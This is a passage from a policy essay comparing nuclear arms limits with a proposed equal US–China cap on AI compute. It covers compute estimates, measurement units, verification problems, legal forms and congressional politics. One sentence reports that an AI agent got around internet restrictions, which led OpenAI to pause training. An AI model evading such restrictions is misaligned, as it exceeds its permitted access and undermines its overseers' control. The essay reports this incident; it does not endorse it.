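The Jackson Amendment compared American limits only with those of the Soviet Union. That was reasonable in 1972, when China had few nuclear weapons and no missile that could reach the continental United States. By early 2026 China had at least 600 warheads and had been adding about 100 a year, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates reported in Tandon's *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* (2026). Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) gives a projection of about 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000 warheads, of which about 1,700 are deployed on long-range missiles and bombers.

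Congress created the Strategic Posture Commission to review US nuclear strategy. Madelyn Creedon, a former Democratic official, chaired it, and Kyl was vice-chairman. In 2023 its members agreed that the United States needed to be able to deter Russia and China at the same time and that existing plans were not enough. They wanted the government to work out what forces this required before it considered new arms control limits. They did not say that the United States must have as many weapons as both rivals combined.

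The argument against a limit equal to Russia's goes roughly like this:

1. American planners aim many of their warheads at the other side's nuclear forces, so new Chinese missile silos create new targets.
2. If the United States used much of its arsenal in a war with Russia, it would still need enough afterwards to deter China.
3. A treaty that holds Washington to Moscow's number, while China builds freely, leaves the United States with less and less to spare.

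The first step depends on what nuclear weapons are for. Assigning two warheads to each of the more than 300 new silos China has built would take over 600 warheads, but the new silos do not reduce a submarine's ability to destroy Chinese cities. Kissinger and Schlesinger disagreed about the same question in 1974. In June 2023, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, took a position closer to Kissinger's, saying that the United States did not need to outnumber its competitors' combined forces to deter them.

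The second step is harder to dismiss, because even a country that only wants to retaliate needs some weapons left over. How many more it needs is a matter of judgement. The United States has over 2,000 warheads in storage or awaiting dismantlement and could load some of them onto existing missiles, although Russia could do much the same.

If the United States insisted on a limit at least as high as the Russian and Chinese limits combined, and Russia insisted on one at least as high as the American limit, the three countries could agree only if China had no weapons. With a Russian limit of 1,550 and a Chinese limit of 1,000, for example, the United States would need 2,550. Russia would then ask for 2,550 as well, which would raise the American requirement to 3,550.

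Russia can also count its rivals' arsenals together. It says that an agreement including China should also cover Britain and France, which together have about 500 warheads. Brezhnev asked for compensation for British and French missiles but dropped the demand at Vladivostok, partly because the Soviet arsenal was so much larger than theirs.

The problem of matching two rivals at once is older than nuclear weapons. From 1889 Britain tried to keep a navy as large as the next two combined, a standard it could no longer afford after the First World War. In 1921 American officers faced a similar problem, because Britain and Japan were allies. The naval treaty allowed those two countries a combined 840,000 tons of capital ships and the United States 525,000. A separate agreement among the United States, Britain, Japan and France replaced the alliance, so the United States no longer had to plan for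 both navies at once. The Senate approved this agreement by 67 votes to 27, only four more than it needed, a few days before it approved the naval limits almost unanimously. Such diplomacy would be much harder today, because the United States has little to offer that would separate Russia from China.

### After New START

The first Trump administration wanted to replace New START with an agreement that included China and covered all types of nuclear weapons, but it failed to negotiate even a short extension with Russia. In early 2021 Biden accepted the full five-year extension that the treaty allowed. The Congressional Research Service explains that he did not need a new Senate vote, because the Senate had consented to the extension clause when it approved the treaty.

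Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty but said Russia would keep to its numerical limits. In 2025 he offered to observe the limits for one more year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), Trump was noncommittal and wanted China in any new agreement. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the American and Russian arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than 50 years.

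Trump then called the treaty "badly negotiated" and proposed a new one. His officials objected less to the equality of the limits than to the countries and weapons those limits left out. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026" and complained about both Russian tactical weapons and China's build-up. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that an arrangement that ignored China would "undoubtedly leave the United States and our allies less safe", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

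Rubio's claim is a poor reason to refuse Putin's offer, though it may be right about a long treaty. The United States would have given up very little in a one-year pause unless it planned to deploy many more warheads in 2026, and the pause would have limited Russia too. A better objection was that Washington had no inspectors in Russia to check that Moscow was keeping its word.

China's foreign ministry said in February that Chinese nuclear forces were on "a totally different scale" from American and Russian ones and that China would not take part in disarmament talks "at this stage". On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Daryl Kimball wrote in December,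 in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), that neither Russia nor China was yet negotiating with the United States.

Kimball suggests that the United States, Russia and China, along with Britain and France, freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they talk. A freeze would hold China to about 600 warheads against roughly 4,000 each for the United States and Russia, so Beijing has reason to refuse. New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, applied equally to all three, would let China more than double its arsenal. Beijing might prefer that, but an American President would have to persuade the Senate to approve a limit that allowed China to keep building.

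## What an equal cap on AI compute would ask of the United States

A common limit on nuclear warheads would let China keep building, because it has far fewer than the United States. A common limit on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, would raise the same problem more sharply. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China. It had about 1.7 times as many deployed missiles and bombers as Russia when New START required it to make nearly all the cuts.

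### How far ahead the United States is

The seven-to-one figure comes from *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware. Using customs records and production data, Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. A data centre in Inner Mongolia run by Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

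In May 2025, Epoch AI put the American share at about three quarters and the Chinese share at 15 percent. That estimate covered only large clusters of chips, so it can't show by itself that China's share has since fallen. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who also used Epoch's data, treated the Chinese figures as minimums because little is known about China's computing infrastructure.

China's share also depends on which chips count as Chinese. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, but leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and arrives at about 14 percent. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, each of which is the peak computing power of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia began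 shipping in 2022. Of a world total of about 20 million, it estimates that China has access to 2.8 million:

- about 900,000 from Chinese manufacturers
- about 460,000 that Chinese buyers legally bought from foreign companies
- about 450,000 from smuggled chips
- about 1 million that Chinese companies rent in other countries, mostly in Southeast Asia.

The first three add up to about 1.8 million inside China, or 9 percent of the world total, close to Epoch's 10 percent. But ChinaTalk estimates the whole at 1.8 million to 4.8 million and calls the answer "unknowable for any tight ranges".

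### Whether the lead is shrinking

The American lead in AI computing power is growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly figures, reports that the United States received 60 to 63 percent of the world's new AI compute each year from 2022 to 2024. The US share rose to 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

China is building quickly too. According to *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper *24 часа*, a Chinese official said in 2026 that China's AI compute had grown by 146 percent in a year, or to about 2.5 times its earlier level. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the world's total grew 2.6 times over a similar period. China's compute was therefore growing at roughly the world average rate, while US compute was growing faster.

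Huawei looks closer to Nvidia when measured by number of chips than by computing power. According to Epoch AI, Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, about 18 percent of the number Nvidia sold. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million in 2026, about 25 percent of Nvidia's 5.9 million. But Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its expected 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

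Epoch expects that share to fall. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. US export controls restrict China's access to the best memory and chipmaking machines. If Huawei had to rely only on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Other Chinese companies also make AI chips. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, expects Chinese vendors to ship 2.1 million high-end AI chips in 2026, more than double the year before. That would still be only about 13 percent of the world market. Within China, these vendors are replacing Nvidia. *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, a Reuters story by Baptista and Pan, reports that Nvidia's shipments to China fell by 44 percent to 678,000 in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000.

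The United States has restricted sales of its most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls have kept most of these chips out but have also encouraged Chinese companies to smuggle chips or rent access to them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict renting, which requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than a small amount of compute.

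Either government could let more Nvidia chips into China, which would shrink the gap faster than Huawei can. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's more recent H200 chips would give China more compute than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 (CFR). About 600,000 H200s were already in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to a Reuters report relayed by Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026). They needed Beijing's permission to enter the mainland in large numbers. Measured by peak computing power, they would add about a third to the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counts inside China.

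People who say that China is catching up in AI often mean its models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, while the United States kept its advantage in compute. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September 2026 estimate that openly available models, many of them Chinese, were three to six months behind the best. It says the gap could since have widened to nine months.

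Chinese models can be nearly as good as American ones even if Chinese developers have much less compute. These developers can learn from published research and train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, so they can reproduce an advance with less compute than it first took. They still need compute to run those models for large numbers of users and to test their own ideas.

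### An equal ceiling at three heights

Suppose the world's AI compute in mid-2026 totals 100 units. By Epoch's figures, the United States has 72, China has 10 and other countries have 18. The table shows what an equal national cap would require at three levels.

| Ceiling for each country | United States, starting at 72 | China, starting at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | May add 18, then must stop | May grow ninefold |
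| 40 | Must give up 32, or 44 percent | May grow fourfold |
| 10 | Must give up 62, or 86 percent | Must stop |

The ceiling of 90 would not require either country to give anything up at the start. At the world's recent growth rate, the United States would reach it in about three months. China, growing 2.5 times a year, would need almost two and a half years. Until China reached the ceiling, the agreement would restrain only the United States.

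Under a cap of 40, the United States would have to shut down almost half of its compute. New START required it to cut deployed missiles and bombers by only about a fifth, and 26 senators voted against the treaty. A cap of 10 would be close to unilateral disarmament, although China would also have to stop building.

A freeze at current levels would not require either country to make cuts, but it would hold China to 10 units and the United States to 72. Beijing could object on the same principle as the Jackson Amendment, that a treaty should not limit one country to a lower level than its rival.

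China might not be able to use its allowance. In 1972 Sam Ervin thought the United States should have the right to equal numbers whether or not it built them. If export controls stayed in place, China would have that kind of right under a ceiling of 90, with no easy way to get the chips. Beijing might then ask Washington to sell them, which would be a larger concession than the ceiling itself. (It might also prefer to wait for Chinese chips, as its handling of the H200s suggests.)

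### A limit on each training run

An agreement could instead limit the number of operations used to train any one model. Suppose the limit is 10²⁷ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, and in practice might manage 40 percent of that. If 300,000 of them run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total is:

300,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 10²⁷

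On ChinaTalk's figures, China has enough compute at home for six such runs at once. The United States, with 72 percent of 20 million H100-equivalents, has enough for 48. (These are upper limits, since many of the chips are scattered across data centres and busy with other work.)

Under an equal cap, no one would have to give up any chips, and the United States could still train more models and serve more users than China. It would lose only the ability to train a larger model than China could. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 similarly limited the size of each underground nuclear test, to 150 kilotons, but not the number of tests. The Senate approved it 98 to 0 in 1990.

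A limit per run would also affect fewer companies. Epoch AI points out that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers, so a national ceiling would cover the chips that other companies use to recommend videos or run older models.

An equal cap would be hard to enforce. Inspectors who can count chips would still have to find out what the chips had been used to compute. A developer could split one large run into several smaller ones, or continue training a finished model and call it a new run. Better training methods would also let developers build more capable models within the same limit, so the agreement would become less restrictive each year.

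### Chips, operations or electricity

The SALT negotiators had to choose between launchers, warheads and throw-weight. Each unit for compute also favours someone.

| Unit | China's share of the world total | Effect of an equal ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 18 percent of those supplied since 2022 | The United States gets more compute, because its chips are stronger |
| Operations per second | About 10 percent | Equal peak computing power, but not equal usefulness |
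| Data-centre power | About 11 percent | The United States gets more compute, because its chips use less electricity for the same work |

The simplest cap would limit the number of chips. But Nvidia's B300 has 6.75 times the peak performance of Huawei's Ascend 950, by Epoch's figures. If each country were allowed a million chips and bought the best its own industry makes, the United States would have almost seven times as much compute. China could then complain about the performance of each chip, as Jackson did about throw-weight.

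Operations per second are closer to what matters, and American export law already uses them. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the November rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's operations per second and the precision of each operation. Linked data centres count together, so a company can't avoid the rule by splitting its chips between buildings. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts the threshold at about 750 H100s.

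Even counts in this unit can be disputed. The Chinese official put his country's AI compute at 2,592 exaflops, or 2,592 billion billion operations per second. An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the figure could mean 1.3 million H100-equivalents if he was counting 8-bit operations, or 2.6 million if he was counting 16-bit ones.

Peak operations are also a poor measure of how well a chip runs a finished model, because that depends heavily on memory. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the export controls. These equal only 224,000 H100s in peak operations, although each H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running models.

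Epoch has tried to measure this ability directly, with an index of how many requests a chip can handle at once. According to a Russian summary, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), one Nvidia GB300 equals eight H200s on this index, a much larger advantage than it has in peak operations. But when Epoch checked the index against a real model, the GB300 handled only about half as much work as predicted. The index isn't ready for use in a treaty, which would need a measure that both governments could calculate the same way.

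Electricity is easier to observe from outside, since a large data centre needs power lines and cooling equipment. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's database of chip owners to put China's share of data-centre power at 11 percent. China's share of computing power in the same database is just over 5 percent. If both figures cover the same chips, Chinese compute uses about twice as much electricity per operation, and an equal power limit would leave the United States with about twice as much compute as China. The limit would also allow more compute with each new generation of chips. Nvidia claims that its latest design delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the one before it.

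American companies might not be able to use a generous power allowance. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, an investment commentary by Heffernan, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. It has electricity but lacks chips, so once it had enough chips, a limit on power would be the easiest of the three limits for it to reach.

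### Whether a shrinking lead would make a cap harder to accept

An equal cap satisfies the non-inferiority rule however low it is set, because the American limit is never lower than the Chinese one. Jackson's reasoning also supports an equal cap, since he distrusted technological leads and wanted equal limits on things that could be counted. If Americans resisted an equal cap, it would be because they were unwilling to give up a lead. It is harder to say whether they would become more unwilling as the lead shrank.

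One reason to expect this is that the concession would be so visible. American companies would have to switch off working data centres while China built new ones. A ceiling of 40 would also appear to give China 30 units it had not yet built. Nixon and Ford answered this kind of criticism by saying the Soviets would have built the weapons anyway, but that answer is weak as long as forecasters expect Huawei to fall further behind.

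These objections get weaker as the lead shrinks. Suppose the United States had 50 units and China 30. A ceiling of 40 would cut US compute by 20 percent instead of 44 percent, and China could increase its compute by a third instead of fourfold. It would also be easier to believe that China would build the extra units without an agreement.

A shrinking American lead could still make agreement harder in other ways. People who are losing a lead may want it back more than they want equality. Polls taken during the SALT II debate moved in that direction, but the dispute over Soviet troops in Cuba probably contributed, so they are only weak evidence of how people react to a shrinking lead. Officials who thought tighter export controls could restore the American advantage would also have a reason to delay an agreement.

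Hidden chips would also matter more under an equal cap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. If China hid 3 units of compute today, the United States would still be far ahead, but if both countries were at an agreed ceiling of 10 units and China hid 3 more, China would be 30 percent ahead. The objection would then be that the cap left the United States inferior after all, much as Paul Robinson complained in 1999 that other countries would not observe the test ban as strictly as the United States.

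On the other hand, a lead is worth less if it will soon disappear. The United States now has 7.2 times as much compute as China. If that ratio halved every year, the two countries would be equal in a little under three years. Under a ten-year agreement on equal limits, the United States would then give up a shrinking lead for three years and avoid being behind for the next seven. If the ratio doubled every year instead, it would give up a growing lead for all ten years. By this argument, the 2026 trend makes an equal cap harder to accept, and a shrinking lead would make it easier.

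The history of SALT partly supports this. In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers, when the United States had several times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union. Moscow wasn't interested. The Pentagon's official history links the American decision to enter SALT to the rough parity that the two sides reached later in the decade. But parity may have mattered mainly because it made the Soviet Union willing to negotiate, and Washington also wanted to avoid an expensive race in missile defences.

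MIRVs are a less encouraging precedent. The United States did not give them up while it alone had them. Even Kissinger's 1973 plan to ban them on land-based missiles would have let the United States keep those already deployed, and the first successful Soviet test ended the chance of such a deal. A lead is worth most in a negotiation when it is large, but that is also when a government least wants to trade it away. By the time the United States was willing to bargain over compute, it might have much less to offer. If China was catching up quickly, it might also expect to do better than equality by waiting.

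On balance, erosion of the US lead seems more likely to help an agreement than to hurt it, because the United States would have less to give up. The worst time for an agreement would probably be early in the decline, when the United States still had most of its lead and many people expected it to recover the rest. A decline caused by smuggling would be worse than one caused by better Chinese chips, because the Senate would be voting on a promise from a government that it thought had just evaded American rules.

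### Where the comparison with missiles fails

The US government could order its own missiles retired, but private companies own most of the country's AI compute. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold over 70 percent of the world's total. Google has about a quarter, several times as much as all Chinese companies combined. A ceiling of 40 would force the government to decide which companies had to shut down chips they had bought, and perhaps to compensate them.

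In 1922 senators could give up a naval lead partly because Congress would no longer have to pay for the ships. A compute cap would save Congress very little, since private investors pay for most data centres. Companies that lost money under the cap would have a strong reason to lobby against the treaty.

Companies also use AI chips to answer customers' questions, write software and run online services. A missile in a silo, by contrast, earns no money, and removing it has little effect outside the armed forces. The Chinese official expects 85 percent of his country's AI compute to go towards running models by 2030, which leaves at most 15 percent for training them. Under a cap, both governments would be limiting part of their civilian economies to reduce a danger that comes from only some uses of the chips.

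Missiles stayed in service for decades, so a ceiling agreed in one year still made sense several years later. But the total stock of AI compute is growing by a factor of 2.6 a year. The Senate voted on New START more than eight months after it was signed, and the world's compute would almost double in that time. The United States would hit the ceiling of 90 before the Senate voted on it. Negotiators could limit the rate of growth instead, but equal growth rates would preserve the American lead, giving China the same reason to refuse as a freeze would.

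Finally, compute is harder to count than missile launchers, which SALT limited because satellites could see them. A satellite can see a data centre but not the chips inside it, and Epoch's estimate of the compute smuggled into China ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Inspectors could avoid some of this uncertainty by tracking chips from the factory, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the world's leading AI chips (Stanford HAI (2026)). They would need separate access to the Chinese factories that supply Huawei.

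An equal cap would also need a rule for rented chips. If a Chinese company rents American-owned chips in Malaysia, the chips could count towards the American ceiling, the Chinese one or neither. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100-equivalents, which is more than half the number it counts inside China and slightly more than Epoch expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

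## How Washington would receive a compute agreement with China

Washington and Beijing have begun to talk about the dangers of AI, but neither has said that the talks cover limits on compute. If they agreed on a cap, the President would have to choose its legal form. He would probably need Congress whichever form he chose, because private companies own most of the chips.

### Four legal forms

| Form | Votes needed | How a later President could leave | Would it satisfy section 33? |
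|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators voting | By giving the notice the treaty requires | Yes |
| Joint resolution | A majority in each house, and usually 60 senators to end debate | By giving notice, though Congress would have to repeal any domestic law | Yes |
| Executive agreement on the President's own authority | None | By giving notice | No |
| Non-binding understanding | None | By ignoring it | It creates no obligation, so the law probably doesn't apply |

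The joint resolution has less of an advantage over a treaty than it seems to. Senators can block an ordinary measure by refusing to end debate, and ending debate usually takes 60 votes, only seven fewer than a treaty needs when all 100 senators vote. The resolution must also pass the House.

Neither form would bind a later President for long. George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty in 2002 on six months' notice, and Trump left the INF Treaty in 2019, both without a Senate vote. Congress can try to prevent this, as it did in 2023 with a law forbidding a President to leave NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. But no President has yet challenged that law.

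An executive agreement needs no vote in Congress, but it gives the President little power over Google or Amazon. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during a war. A President who ordered companies to switch off chips would face the same objection. In 2023 Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The rule did not limit those runs, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

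Even a treaty would probably need a separate law to bind companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which also regulates private industry, is a good precedent. The Senate approved it in 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. In 1998 Congress passed a law that made chemical companies report on their work and admit international inspectors. The House would therefore vote on almost any compute cap that companies had to obey.

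### Whether a company's chips count as armaments

Section 33 requires a treaty or a new law before the United States binds itself to a militarily significant limit on its armed forces or armaments. A chip in a Google data centre is hard to describe as an armament of the United States, because it belongs to a company and does mostly civilian work. The Commerce Department also controls exports of such chips as goods with both civilian and military uses, and they are not on the State Department's list of munitions. A President could reasonably claim that section 33 does not cover a limit on commercial chips.

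That claim would be weaker for a ceiling on a country's total compute. The Pentagon runs software in data centres owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, so a national ceiling would limit the armed forces too. A senator could also quote President Trump, who told reporters on 20 November, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. He was using "SI", for "super intelligence", as his administration's name for AI. If AI will decide who wins, a limit on the chips that run it is militarily significant.

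Exempting military computers would keep the cap outside section 33, but it would also exempt some of the systems other governments fear most. No court seems to have ruled on how section 33 applies to goods like these. Congress would be more likely to enforce its own reading by refusing to pass the legislation the cap would need.

### An administration that wants to stay ahead

In the White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 as *Winning the Race*, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". An equal cap would meet Henry Jackson's standard, but by the plan's standard equality with China is a failure.

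Trump publicly held to this aim through September 2026, even as his officials prepared to discuss AI safety with China. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a July *Reuters* report that the two governments would hold their first AI dialogue of his administration before Xi Jinping's visit. They held it during trade consultations a few days before Xi arrived, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

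After the two presidents met, the White House announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to share. On 26 September Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

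Three days later he signed a White House accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described it as a plan for the companies to police themselves. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no one can enforce it in court.

It is unclear whether the dialogue met again by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on 19 November, but news reports do not mention a separate session of officials.

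Bessent announced the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Beijing wrote that AI should stay under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024 that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

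Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, a change from September, though KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. Frudd reports that Trump told Fox News he could accept "reasonable" rules, but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", a condition that a low cap on total compute would not meet.

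Bessent was clearer than Trump about which rules the administration could accept. He said on 20 November that keeping humans in charge of military operations had "nothing to do with competition", but that in the AI race "we must stay ahead". Washington can warn China about an accident, compare testing methods or promise human control without giving up any of its lead, but accepting an equal compute cap would mean giving some of it up.

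Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports his view that the United States has the advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and this belief gives Beijing a reason to wait.

Bessent does not think the lead is disappearing. He said China was probably "many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

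### What members of Congress want from the lead

Members of Congress have spoken and voted much more on chip exports than on a compute agreement with China. In November 2025 Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a resolution on preserving American "primacy in artificial intelligence". Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025) reports that the resolution supported keeping the most advanced chips from China.

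The votes on chip bills were lopsided:

- In October 2025 the Senate passed its annual defence bill by 77 votes to 20. The bill included a proposal by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, to make chipmakers serve American buyers before selling to China. Congress dropped the proposal from the final law.
- In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill by Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to chips that foreign customers use over the internet.
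- The same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill by its Republican chairman, Brian Mast of Florida, to let Congress block sales of advanced AI chips to China.

The defence bill is the weakest evidence, because senators were voting on hundreds of other provisions at the same time. The two House votes are harder to dismiss. But we can't infer from them how these members would vote on an equal cap, because most voters lose nothing when the US denies chips to China, while a cap would close data centres in some members' districts.

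Some of the senators who most want to deny chips to China also want an AI agreement with it. On 23 September 2026, 17 Democrats led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wrote to Trump before Xi's visit. They asked for a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use advanced models, with "technological verification" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). They also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development and cited American arms agreements with the Soviet Union as a precedent (IANS, *US senators seek AI safety pact with China*, 2026).

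Warren signed the letter. A photo in Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) shows her the same day with Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, at a news conference on the summit. Schumer was pressing Trump to restrict China's access to American chips and chipmaking equipment. An earlier letter signed by Warren, Van Hollen and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, quoted by Firstpost, objected to the administration's use of export controls as "a bargaining chip" in trade talks.

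These positions are consistent, because a senator can think that China should have fewer chips and that both countries should train smaller models. But together they rule out an obvious bargain. If Beijing asked for access to American chips in return for accepting a cap, Trump might lose some of the senators most interested in an agreement.

The 17 senators who signed are 50 short of the 67 needed for a treaty, and none is a Republican. Signing committed them to very little, since they asked Trump to consider a pause and did not specify its terms. But Van Hollen and Tammy Duckworth of Illinois sit on the Foreign Relations Committee, which would receive a treaty first. In a statement in May, they and eight other Democrats on the committee criticized Trump's summit in Beijing but called dialogue with China "important to maintain".

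Republican senators have said less about an agreement, though some share the worry about AI. In May, Senator Jim Banks wrote to five senior officials about the security risks of advanced models (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight*, 2026). He praised the administration's handling of those risks and treated competition with China as part of the same problem. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, went further, urging Trump to negotiate "a strong international agreement" with Xi to end the race.

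The House would vote on a joint resolution or on the law to carry out a treaty. In September, Democratic members including Sara Jacobs and Ami Bera called for sustained talks with China. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. She was describing domestic policy, so her position doesn't depend on China's agreement.

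### Companies and voters

Some of the companies that a cap would restrict have asked for a slower pace. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination within the industry, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised to match that. Neither promised to train smaller models if China did the same.

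The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quoted leading AI companies' calls for a coordinated slowdown but noted that these had not led to a formal pause at the companies it discussed. It argued that important groups might not take the idea seriously until the American or Chinese government did, and wanted American officials to raise it at the September talks. Later that month, OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models to repair its own safeguards after an agent got around internet restrictions. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in those safeguards.

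A strict cap would hurt the leading companies, which have spent the most on large training runs, even though they can also gain from a rule that stops others from catching up. Self-interest is therefore a weak reason to discount these appeals. A better reason for caution is that asking for an agreement is much easier than complying with one. Companies also have different interests. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, favoured selling chips to China, as did Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to KJZZ. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested in September that the industry did not need to slow down. Two months later his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that humans might lose control of superintelligence, though he did not call for a cap in the passages VOA quotes.

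Polls leave open whether Americans would accept an equal limit with China. In a spring 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a research group, about 80 percent of Americans said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. About as many said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Someone could hold both views, and most respondents evidently did. Neither question asked them to accept an equal limit, which would have forced them to choose between the two.

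Many voters dislike data centres, so they might welcome having fewer under a cap. KJZZ reports that in the November 2026 midterm elections, voters from both parties opposed unlimited growth in data centres. They objected to noise, pollution and other local problems, not to the American lead over China. Still, a senator could vote for fewer data centres without upsetting every constituent, much as senators in 1922 could vote for fewer battleships.

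### What the published drafts would limit

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organization that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

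These limits are very low. About 300 H100 chips, a thousandth of the number in the earlier example, would reach the banned amount of compute in 100 days.

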